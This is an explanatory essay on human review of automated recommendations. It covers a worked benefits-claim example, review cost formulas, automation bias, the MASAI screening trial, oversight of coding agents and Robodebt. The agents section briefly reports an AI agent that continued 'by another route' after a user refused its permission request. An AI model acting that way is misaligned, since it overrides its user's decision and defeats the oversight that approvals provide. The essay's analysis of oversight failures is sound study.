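# Human Review of Automated Recommendations: When to Inspect and Test a System Before Relying on It

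## What human review of automated recommendations means

Human review of automated recommendations means that a person checks what a computer system proposes before an organisation acts on it, or soon enough afterwards to correct a mistake. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, insurers to sort claims, hospitals to read scans and law firms to find documents relevant to a dispute. The output may be a score, a ranking, a label, a summary or a proposed action. Any of these is a recommendation if a person may use it to make a decision.

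Researchers usually treat human review of automated recommendations as part of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It consists of monitoring, which means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, and intervening, which can range from correcting one output to redesigning the system. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less frequent or less severe, so a reviewer who improves nothing isn't effective. Many systems that make automated recommendations contain no AI, only rules written by people.

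### One claim, from form to letter

In an invented example, Ruth applies to her county for a housing benefit, which is open to people whose income over the last three months averaged no more than $1,800 a month. She uploads payslips for $1,650, $1,700 and $2,350, the last of which includes $500 of back pay for work she did the year before. She also writes in a text box that she now looks after her disabled mother at home. The payslips and the note are the inputs. The county's system averages the payslips, gets $1,900, and shows a caseworker, Daniel, the recommendation "deny: income over limit". Daniel accepts or changes the recommendation, and the county sends Ruth a letter with the decision.

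This recommendation is wrong in two ways. Under the scheme's regulations, back pay counts as income for the months in which the claimant earned it, so Ruth's average is $1,733 and she qualifies. The denial is an error of commission, which is something wrong that the output states or a wrong action it prompts. The regulations also grant a supplement to anyone caring for a disabled relative at home, but Daniel's screen doesn't mention it. That is an error of omission, which is something consequential that the output leaves out or an action nobody takes because nothing prompted it. The omission is probably harder to notice, because Daniel can compare the stated income with the payslips, but the screen shows nothing about the supplement for him to check.

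A person could have caught these mistakes at four points, the earliest of which is before the county switches the system on. At that point someone can inspect the system, which means reading its rules, inputs, code or stated reasons to see how it reaches its outputs. Suppose the income check is an explicit rule, a written condition and consequence that a person can read, apply by hand and dispute. A benefits lawyer who reads "if the average of the last three payslips exceeds $1,800, recommend denial" may well ask what happens to back pay. Inspection reveals much less if the denial came from an opaque model, such as a large neural network, whose path from input to output nobody can follow by reading it.

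Testing works on either kind of system. The county runs the system on, for example, 1,000 old claims with known answers and counts the errors. If 60 come out wrong and 45 of those involve irregular pay, the county has located the fault without reading the code. But the test can miss errors if the known answers are themselves wrong. If last year's caseworkers also overlooked the carer's supplement, a system that leaves it out will pass. Testing can also check a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The score is calibrated if outputs scored 90% are right 90% of the time. Even then, one in ten of those outputs is wrong, and Ruth's could be one of them.

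The next stage is case review, in which a person checks one recommendation. Here, Daniel reviews Ruth's file before the letter goes out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on this stage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

After the letter goes out, an auditor may select Ruth's file in a sample, or Ruth may appeal and get a case review. By then she may have missed her rent. EDPS adds that sampling doesn't help people whose files aren't selected. Appeals can also miss errors, because Ruth may well query an income figure she knows is wrong but is unlikely to appeal over a supplement she has never heard of.

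What happens after someone finds the mistake also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone with the authority to do so retrains or redesigns the system. If Daniel corrects Ruth's file but doesn't report the mistake, the system will wrongly deny the next claimant with back pay too.

### Approving, monitoring and deciding

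Daniel's job could take more than one form. In a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished a human "in the loop", who approves the system's output, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and can intervene. The two roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. When Daniel is off sick, no denial letters go out if he has to approve each one, but all of them do, including Ruth's, if he only watches a dashboard with a stop button.

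A related distinction separates decision-support tools from systems that decide. A decision-support tool analyses data and suggests options, and a person makes the final choice. A system that decides would deny Ruth's claim by itself, whether or not anyone was watching. (What the law counts as human review is a separate matter, and a later section deals with it.)

EDPS explains why calling the county's system a decision-support tool may not mean much. Before a suggestion reaches the screen, the system has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them. Daniel sees an average of $1,900 and has to look for the payslip that undermines it. If he accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated, whatever his formal role, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". EDPS therefore recommends a presumption of automation by default, under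 which an organisation treats a tool as though it operated autonomously if reviewers rely heavily on it, and builds its safeguards to match.

Reviewers who nearly always agree with a system may be relying on it too heavily. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove over-reliance, because a flawless reviewer would also agree 95% of the time with a system that is right 95% of the time.

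The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers change, does not show whether those changes were right. Suppose the county's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the caseworkers change 50, for an override rate of 5%. If they corrected all 50 wrong recommendations, their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, is 100%. But suppose they corrected only 10, and the other 40 changes were wrongful overrides, in which a reviewer replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision. The override rate is still 5%, but the catch rate is 20%, and the county ends up with 80 wrong decisions instead of the 50 it would have had with no review.

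The override rate is easy to collect because the software logs it. The catch rate is harder to measure because nobody knows in daily work which recommendations were wrong. A supervisor can estimate it by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Trusting too much and too little

Daniel relies on the system whenever he signs off a recommendation without working out the answer himself. This is safe for most claims, and there would be little point in having the system if he redid every sum. It becomes a problem when he signs off a claim even though the payslip in front of him has "arrears" printed on it.

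This is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output, or to overlook what it did not flag, despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This covers errors of commission, as when Daniel follows the wrong denial, and errors of omission, as when he misses the supplement because the system did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research has found both in settings such as aviation, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The report mentions several possible causes: people miss signs of a problem, assume that the system knows better,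 or take a mental shortcut.

People also err by relying too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this error in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their example, a driver who picks a bad detour shrugs it off but loses faith in a GPS that picks the same one. In their first experiment, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus over ten more rounds. Across five such studies, people who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

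"Algorithm" here covers simple written rules as well as statistical models, so people may still be averse to a system they can read. Participants had to choose between using the model for all ten rounds and not using it at all, whereas a reviewer judges one case at a time. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people abandoning a tool than about people overriding it too often.

Later work has also made aversion look less like a general trait. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier research, that covered more than 160 studies. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment; otherwise, they avoided it. So Daniel may be happy to leave an income calculation to a machine, while Ruth, whose mother is involved, may not be.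 Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, also finds neither blanket aversion nor blanket appreciation, and argues that people should rely on a system in proportion to what it can do. Daniel would then trust income figures less when a payslip shows arrears, and about as much as before when it doesn't.

### Bainbridge's argument

Reviewers who mean well and have been warned about bias may still fail, because the job may be badly suited to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of this worry, describes chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

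People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

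Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An operator who used to run the plant by hand and now only monitors it may, in effect, have become inexperienced. People learn how the process behaves through use and feedback, and they recall that knowledge well only if they recall it often. Yet operators tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training one.

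Even a well-trained reviewer faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors more precisely. The reviewer therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, only whether its decisions look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why the reviewer's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

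Time pressure is less of a problem in a benefits office. Ruth's claim can wait until the afternoon, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. But the point about practice still applies almost fully. A caseworker who spent ten years calculating awards by hand will probably spot back pay at a glance, while one who has only ever clicked "approve" may not know that it matters. There are signs of this in medicine too. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours during colonoscopy after several months of working with AI assistance.

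### Transparency, efficiency and completeness

Bainbridge also saw that if an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even when other methods would work better. Making a system easier to check can therefore make it perform worse.

Transparency means that a person can follow how the system got from the inputs to the recommendation. For example, Daniel can redo the average of three payslips by hand. Efficiency depends on how much time and money each right decision takes. The system might process in one night the claims that would keep Daniel's office busy for a month. Completeness means that nothing important is missing, so a complete recommendation on Ruth's claim would include the carer's supplement as well as her income.

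It is hard to have all three in full. A short list of rules is easy to follow, but it has no rule for a remark in a text box. The county could add rules for carers, lodgers and students, but the list would eventually become too long for anyone to read. A large language model might pick up the remark about Ruth's mother, but nobody could tell by reading the model why that remark affected its output and another didn't. Caseworkers could read every text box themselves, but that would bring back the month of work. Some improvements don't require such a trade-off. Rewriting the income rule to count pay in the month the claimant earned it would fix Ruth's denial and leave the rule about as easy to read.

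## Deciding how much checking a recommendation needs

The county pays for the time Daniel and his colleagues spend checking claims, and when they wrongly override the system, the harm can outweigh the good they do by correcting its mistakes. So more checking isn't always better, especially when the system is already fairly accurate.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and L the loss if the county acts on a wrong one. With no review, the expected loss per claim is p·L. Reviewers with a catch rate of d correct that share of the wrong recommendations, which saves p·d·L per claim on average. But they also overturn a share f of the right recommendations, the wrongful-override rate. Each of these overrides causes a loss of M, so together they cost (1 − p)·f·M per claim. Finally, each review costs c in staff time. Review therefore pays when

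p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

Suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000 whether it comes from the system or from a caseworker, so L and M are equal. The caseworkers catch 40% of wrong recommendations (a later section explains why catch rates can be that low) and overturn 1% of right ones. A review takes 20 minutes of a caseworker's time at $45 an hour, so c is $15.

If 2% of recommendations are wrong, review saves 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40 per claim. Wrongful overrides cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $49, and $15 of staff time brings the total to $64, so the county would save $24 per claim by accepting every recommendation unread. If 10% are wrong, review saves $200 per claim and costs $60, so it is worth having. Review breaks even when about 3.2% of recommendations are wrong.

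Paying caseworkers less wouldn't make review worthwhile at a 2% error rate, because even unpaid caseworkers would do $49 of damage to prevent $40. At that rate, the system makes 49 right recommendations for every wrong one. For each wrong recommendation, caseworkers correct 0.4 claims on average and introduce errors into 0.49.

Now suppose they overturn only 1 in 500 correct recommendations, so f is 0.002. With 2% of recommendations wrong, wrongful overrides cost $9.80, the total cost is $24.80, and review gains about $15 per claim. The break-even point drops to about 1.2%. A supervisor who looks through a few dozen files couldn't tell a wrongful override rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 500, yet whether the county should review these claims at all depends on that difference. This is why d and f need to be measured, which a later section covers.

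L and M can also differ. If the system mostly errs by denying claims and the caseworkers mostly err by granting them, L is a family's missed rent and M is an overpayment, some of which the county may recover. With M at $1,000 and f back at 1%, wrongful overrides again cost $9.80, and review is worth its cost.

### Losses that the formula misses

The county may be tempted to count only its own losses. Say a wrong denial costs the county $200 in appeal handling. Even if 10% of recommendations are wrong, review saves the county only $8 per claim, less than the $15 it spends on the caseworker's time. Once Ruth's losses are included, the same review saves $200 per claim. So the county shouldn't decide alone what goes into L. A regulator or a claimants' organisation has less reason to want a low figure.

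Some people may also have a legal right to a human decision, whether or not review is worthwhile under the formula, as a later section on the law explains. If the system were wrong in 0.5% of cases, review would not be worthwhile under the formula, but the county would still have to provide it to anyone entitled to it. The county could then use the formula only to decide what else to check.

Case review is still the right tool in both of those situations, but it is a poor main safeguard against irreversible harm, errors that affect many people at once, and mistakes that take years to become apparent. Where those are risks, people need evidence about the system before they rely on it at all.

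An average cost doesn't show whether harm can be undone. A hundred late payments that cost $50 each count the same as one eviction that costs $5,000, but the county can make up for a late payment and may not be able to get Ruth's flat back. With a catch rate of 40%, most wrong recommendations still go through. If some of them lead to irreversible harm, the county needs good evidence beforehand that such cases are very rare, or it needs to delay the harmful step until someone has independently established the facts.

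Errors can also be correlated because they share a cause. A 2% error rate could mean twenty unrelated errors in every 1,000 claims, or a single fault in the income rule that affects 2,000 of the year's 100,000 claimants. Reviewers are likely to miss the shared fault because they had the same training. If Daniel doesn't know how the regulations treat back pay, his colleagues may not either, so their catch rate for this fault could be close to zero even if it is 40% overall. Inspection or testing could find the fault before it affects anyone.

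Slow feedback makes p unreliable. A county that counts only successful appeals as errors will overestimate its system's accuracy, since appeals rarely expose omissions like Ruth's supplement. In cancer screening, a tumour that everyone missed may not be found for two years. Reviewers can't help much here because they don't know the right answer either. Someone has to follow a group of cases until the right answers are known, preferably in a trial before the system is in general use.

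### Choosing which cases to review

A single error rate for the whole system may hide large differences between cases. In the test of 1,000 old claims described earlier, the county's system got 60 wrong, 45 of which involved irregular pay. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 claimants had irregular pay. The system is then wrong on 30% of their claims and on under 2% of the others. With the original figures for the caseworkers, reviewing all 1,000 claims gains $58,000. Reviewing only the 150 gains $82,500, because it avoids the other 850 reviews, which together lose $24,500. The county can select the 150 claims with one line of code and doesn't need a confidence estimate from the system.

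Where no such visible feature exists, organisations often use confidence scores to choose which outputs to check. The classic method is Chow's reject rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. The rule is that a machine should decline to answer when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of a mistake. If declining costs $15 and a mistake costs $5,000, the limit is 0.3%, and every output with a score below 99.7% goes to a person.

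That threshold assumes that the reviewer is always right. For caseworkers who catch 40% of mistakes and overturn 1% of correct recommendations, the break-even point is a 3.2% chance of error, so the county should send them only outputs that score below about 96.8%. Reviewing outputs that score between 96.8% and 99.7% would lose money on average.

Chow's rule also needs a calibrated score. If outputs scored 97% are right only 90% of the time, the county will accept them without review even though reviewing each one would gain $140.

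A more recent approach, learning to defer, trains the system to judge who is likelier to be right. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the usual training objective. For each case x, a gating function g(x) gives the probability that the AI makes the decision, and 1 − g(x) is the probability that a human expert does. Training minimises the expected value of

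(1 − g(x)) · [human wrong] + g(x) · [AI wrong]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Under Chow's rule, a blurred scan that the AI finds difficult goes to a radiologist. Under learning to defer it stays with the AI if radiologists do even worse on blurred scans. The expert in this set-up decides the case, whereas Daniel starts from a recommendation, so a county that wanted to use the method would have to train it on how caseworkers perform after seeing the system's answer.

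Zhang and colleagues point out that learning to defer normally treats the expert's accuracy as constant. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. Their system also counts the cases the expert has already handled, and models accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling. A hard case may therefore go to a fresh expert but stay with the AI late in the day. The method beat earlier ones on several image-classification datasets, whatever share of cases the AI kept. The experts' fatigue was simulated, though, so the result shows only that the method works if people tire roughly as modeled.

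Both approaches depend on the right cases reaching a person, and a 2026 experiment shows that this can fail badly. UK government guidance describes sending uncertain AI outputs to human reviewers. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested such a rule on 1,200 questions that MPs had put to the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then about two years old, sorted the questions into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. Yorke ran the model in eight configurations, varying, for example, whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. All eight were about equally accurate, between 68.2% and 70.3%.

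The review rule flagged any output with a score below 0.99. This was 36.0% of outputs under the default configuration but only 0.9% when the model was prompted to reason step by step. Across all eight configurations, the share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. An organisation could therefore change the prompt, keep the same written policy, and find that its reviewers had almost no outputs to check.

Under the default configuration, the score helped. Accuracy was 83.6% among the unflagged outputs, against 69.6% overall. But about a third of the labels that differed from the human coding would never have reached a reviewer. Under step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 68.7% among the unflagged outputs and 68.5% overall, and nearly all the mistakes would have gone unreviewed.

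Yorke took the score from the probability the model gave to a topic code at one point in its output. When the model reasons first, that point may come before its final answer, so the 0.9% may be a poor measure of how confident the model was in its label. The human coders could also be wrong about some questions, and no reviewers took part. The experiment does show that an organisation has to test the model, score and reviewers together, because it can learn very little from the threshold alone.

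Sending reviewers only the cases on which several configurations disagree has a similar weakness. All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, but 191 of those labels, or 21%, differed from the human coding. The configurations used the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

However an organisation selects cases for checking, it should also check a random sample of the rest to find out what its selection method misses. Someone should work out the sampled cases from scratch, because caseworkers who catch 40% of mistakes when reviewing recommendations would find only 6 out of 15.

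### Whether the reviewers have time

Suppose 30 claims arrive each hour and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every claim would take 600 minutes of work per hour, or ten caseworkers working without breaks. If the county has six caseworkers, it has 360 minutes. It can review 18 of the claims properly, or spend 12 minutes on each of the 30 and risk missing errors.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, states the general condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If it does, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and the catch rate falls. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

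A manager may mistake this decline for an improvement in the system. The county handles 1,200 claims in a 40-hour week, and at an error rate of 6%, 72 of the recommendations are wrong. With a catch rate of 40%, caseworkers correct about 29 and miss 43. If the rush halves their catch rate, they correct about 14 and miss 58. The manager then sees half as many corrections, even though the system makes the same number of errors.

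The county can solve its problem by choosing which claims to review. Claims with irregular pay make up 15% of the total, or 4.5 an hour, and reviewing them at the normal pace takes 90 minutes of staff time per hour. Six caseworkers can do that and still have time to check a random sample of the other claims and spend longer on the difficult ones.

Hiring can also help, but not for long if the work keeps growing. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. The growth rates are assumptions, and the model is meant for places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to produce more. Naito expects less trouble in medical diagnosis by a fixed staff, because a hospital has more control over its caseload. Breast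 screening and software development illustrate the difference.

### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The second reading is a kind of case review, and it is expensive because the vast majority of the women don't have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could determine which mammograms needed a second reading.

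In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned women to either standard double reading without AI or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell into each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after a first reading without the marks. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

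If a tenth of examinations get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found a similar reduction of 44.2%, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the rate of false alarms was not significantly higher with AI.

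The researchers couldn't tell from these figures how many cancers the radiologists had missed. They had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both.

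The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more because the AI-supported method would save work. The method met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

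It is less clear what the extra detected cancers mean. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

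Still, the MASAI trial is about as good as evidence for reduced checking gets. The researchers planned an early safety analysis after 80,000 women had enrolled, and would have had reason to stop if the AI group's detection rate had been 3 per 1,000 or lower, but it was 6.1. They also kept a radiologist on every examination, which was wise because in earlier studies of the same software version, only 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10. A programme that dropped human reading for lower scores couldn't rely on MASAI's results.

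Other hospitals should be careful about copying even the tested method. All the readings took place at one site, where 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year, and only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. Radiologists in the AI group also had the risk scores and the marks on the images. The trial therefore tested these aids together with single reading, and the marks may have helped the single reader catch some of what a second reader would have caught.

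### Software agents

Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by writing code, running it and changing files. The person in charge has to judge both the finished code and the actions along the way. The software stops to ask permission before some of these actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Unlike a hospital, a developer can also double the amount of work to check at any time by starting a second agent.

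For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. Most did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits, drafting a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, they had to review large amounts of code that they hadn't written and understood only superficially. When they found a mistake and told the agent to fix it, they felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed other parts.

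So they took shortcuts. Many treated a sensible plan as a sign that the agent had done what it planned, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Passing tests can be good evidence, but only if they cover what matters, and the agent may have written the tests too. They also skimmed summaries, and when the agent used a programming library they didn't know, some simply trusted it. Some reviewed more carefully, including one developer who read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make reviewing harder.

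A larger survey suggests that these habits are common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so was highest for access to the internet and other connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%.

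Developers who check code carefully may not check actions any more carefully than others do. In the survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't, at 70% against 43%. The survey relied on what developers said about themselves and can't show whether this knowledge made them less careful, but the result suggests that warnings about the risks won't be enough. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without a close look, perhaps because they had something concrete to examine.

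*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request left out information they needed. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Some users turned approvals off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests take 100 minutes, which may be more time than the task is worth.

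A tired reviewer's approval is also weak evidence that the agent deserves more freedom. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, people may keep approving requests out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work. A company that loosens its controls after a thousand approvals may be relying on decisions that nobody thought about.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing beforehand can't cover everything either, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. They conclude that people need to supervise agents during the work, with better tools and more support than they have now. Such supervision may help, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did it, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe how attention fades. If p is hard to establish in advance and d is low, the most promising term left in the formula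 is L, the loss when something goes wrong.

A sandbox reduces L by letting the agent run commands in a closed-off environment, where it can't reach anything outside. Most mistakes there do little harm, so most commands don't need a person's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut the number of approval requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. That would reduce 200 requests to 32. The method depends on the sandbox being set up correctly, which people can check by inspecting and testing it before use.

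The other ways to reduce requests also have drawbacks. An "always allow" button spares the user from answering the same question again, but it also lets through later actions of the same type that may be far more dangerous. Users can approve a whole plan instead of each step, but this works only if the agent follows the plan. They can also hand approvals to a second AI model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this was often the only alternative that commercial agents offered, and that users might have little or no control over it. The second model has its own catch rate and wrongful overrides, so someone has to test it too.

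A developer who gets only 32 requests has time to read them, particularly if most concern actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a live database. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for such actions. But a refusal works only if the software enforces it. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent then continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

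## Inspecting explicit rules and opaque judgements

Daniel gets 20 minutes with one claim, while an auditor who inspects the county's system before launch can spend weeks on it. Finding one fault at that stage may spare thousands of claimants a wrong letter. How much the auditor can learn depends mostly on whether the system applies explicit rules or relies on an opaque model.

### Auditing a set of rules

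Suppose the county's system consists of 40 written rules. The auditor compares each rule with the regulation behind it and finds that the income rule mishandles back pay. The auditor then checks that each regulation has a rule to carry it out, and finds that the carer's supplement has none. Someone who read only the 40 rules would have no reason to look for the missing one.

The auditor also looks for gaps and contradictions in the rules. A claimant who started work last month has only one payslip, but the income rule needs three. Another claimant has too much in savings, which triggers a denial, but has just left a refuge, which triggers an automatic approval. The software will produce a result in both cases, perhaps by applying the first matching line of code, and the auditor has to find out whether that result is lawful.

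The auditor then tests the boundary cases around the $1,800 income limit by entering $1,799.99, $1,800.00 and $1,800.01. If a programmer typed "at least" where the rule needs "more than", the system will wrongly deny a claimant whose income is exactly $1,800, and tests on ordinary incomes will probably never reveal the error.

Finally, the auditor traces one decision by hand. Ruth's payslips add up to $5,700, and a third of that is $1,900, so the recommendation under the income rule should be denial. If the system's output is different, either the code doesn't match the written rules or the system received different data, and the auditor can't find either fault just by reading the rules.

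The auditor can check every combination of conditions if there are few enough of them. If a benefits decision depends on whether the claimant lives in the county, rents their home, has income under the limit, has savings under the limit and cares for a relative, those five yes-or-no conditions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A benefits lawyer can write down the right answer for each in an afternoon. Each further condition doubles the number, so thirty give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. A computer can run them all, but a lawyer who spent one second on each would need 34 years to supply the right answers. The auditor then has to choose a sample, even though every rule is readable. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tested rules for Dutch environmental permits exhaustively, with a limit of 1,024 combinations per set of rules, equivalent to ten yes-or-no inputs.

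A SAT solver can help with some of this. It is a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, and it can often rule out huge groups of combinations at once. The auditor can use it to look for any claimant whom the rules both approve and deny. If it proves that there is none, the auditor doesn't have to go through the billion cases for that fault. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a similar use of formal logic to detect an inconsistency in the US tax code, which GPT-4o struggled to find without an expert's guidance. But logic can't show that the rules match the law, because a consistent set of rules can still leave out the carer's supplement.

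The auditor can do all this only if they can see the rules. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) notes that no US government agency makes its benefits eligibility code open source. Ruth's lawyer would probably have to infer the income rule from her letter.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that almost anyone could understand, and it ran for more than four years although it was unlawful. The government introduced it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. Its main method, income averaging, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving payments.

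A student might earn A$13,000 between July and December, then stop working and claim benefits from January until the Australian financial year ends in June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500. In an article for Austaxpolicy, the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explained that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time work. The method also contradicted policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

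An auditor who compared the rule with the law would have rejected it. ANU Reporter recounts that Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging, but the scheme stayed in place. The New Daily (2023) reported that the later inquiry heard evidence that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It had demanded A$1.73 billion in total, according to Mortgage Business.

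The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Because the rule was readable, critics could state exactly what was wrong with it and win cases at the tribunal. The scheme continued because the people who understood the fault had no power to stop it. An auditor reviewing a system before launch therefore needs to report to someone who can refuse to launch it, and should have a written legal basis for each rule before approving it.

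### Probing an opaque model

If the county uses a neural network instead, the auditor has no list of 40 rules to compare with the regulations. The auditor can still run the network on old claims and count the errors (the next section covers how many claims that takes). They can also change one input at a time. Removing the $500 of back pay from Ruth's file should change the result, and replacing her name shouldn't. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) applies a related idea to tax software, checking how the output changes across related taxpayers. Such comparisons are useful when the county doesn't know exactly what each claimant should get. If two claimants differ only in income, the one who earns more shouldn't get more.

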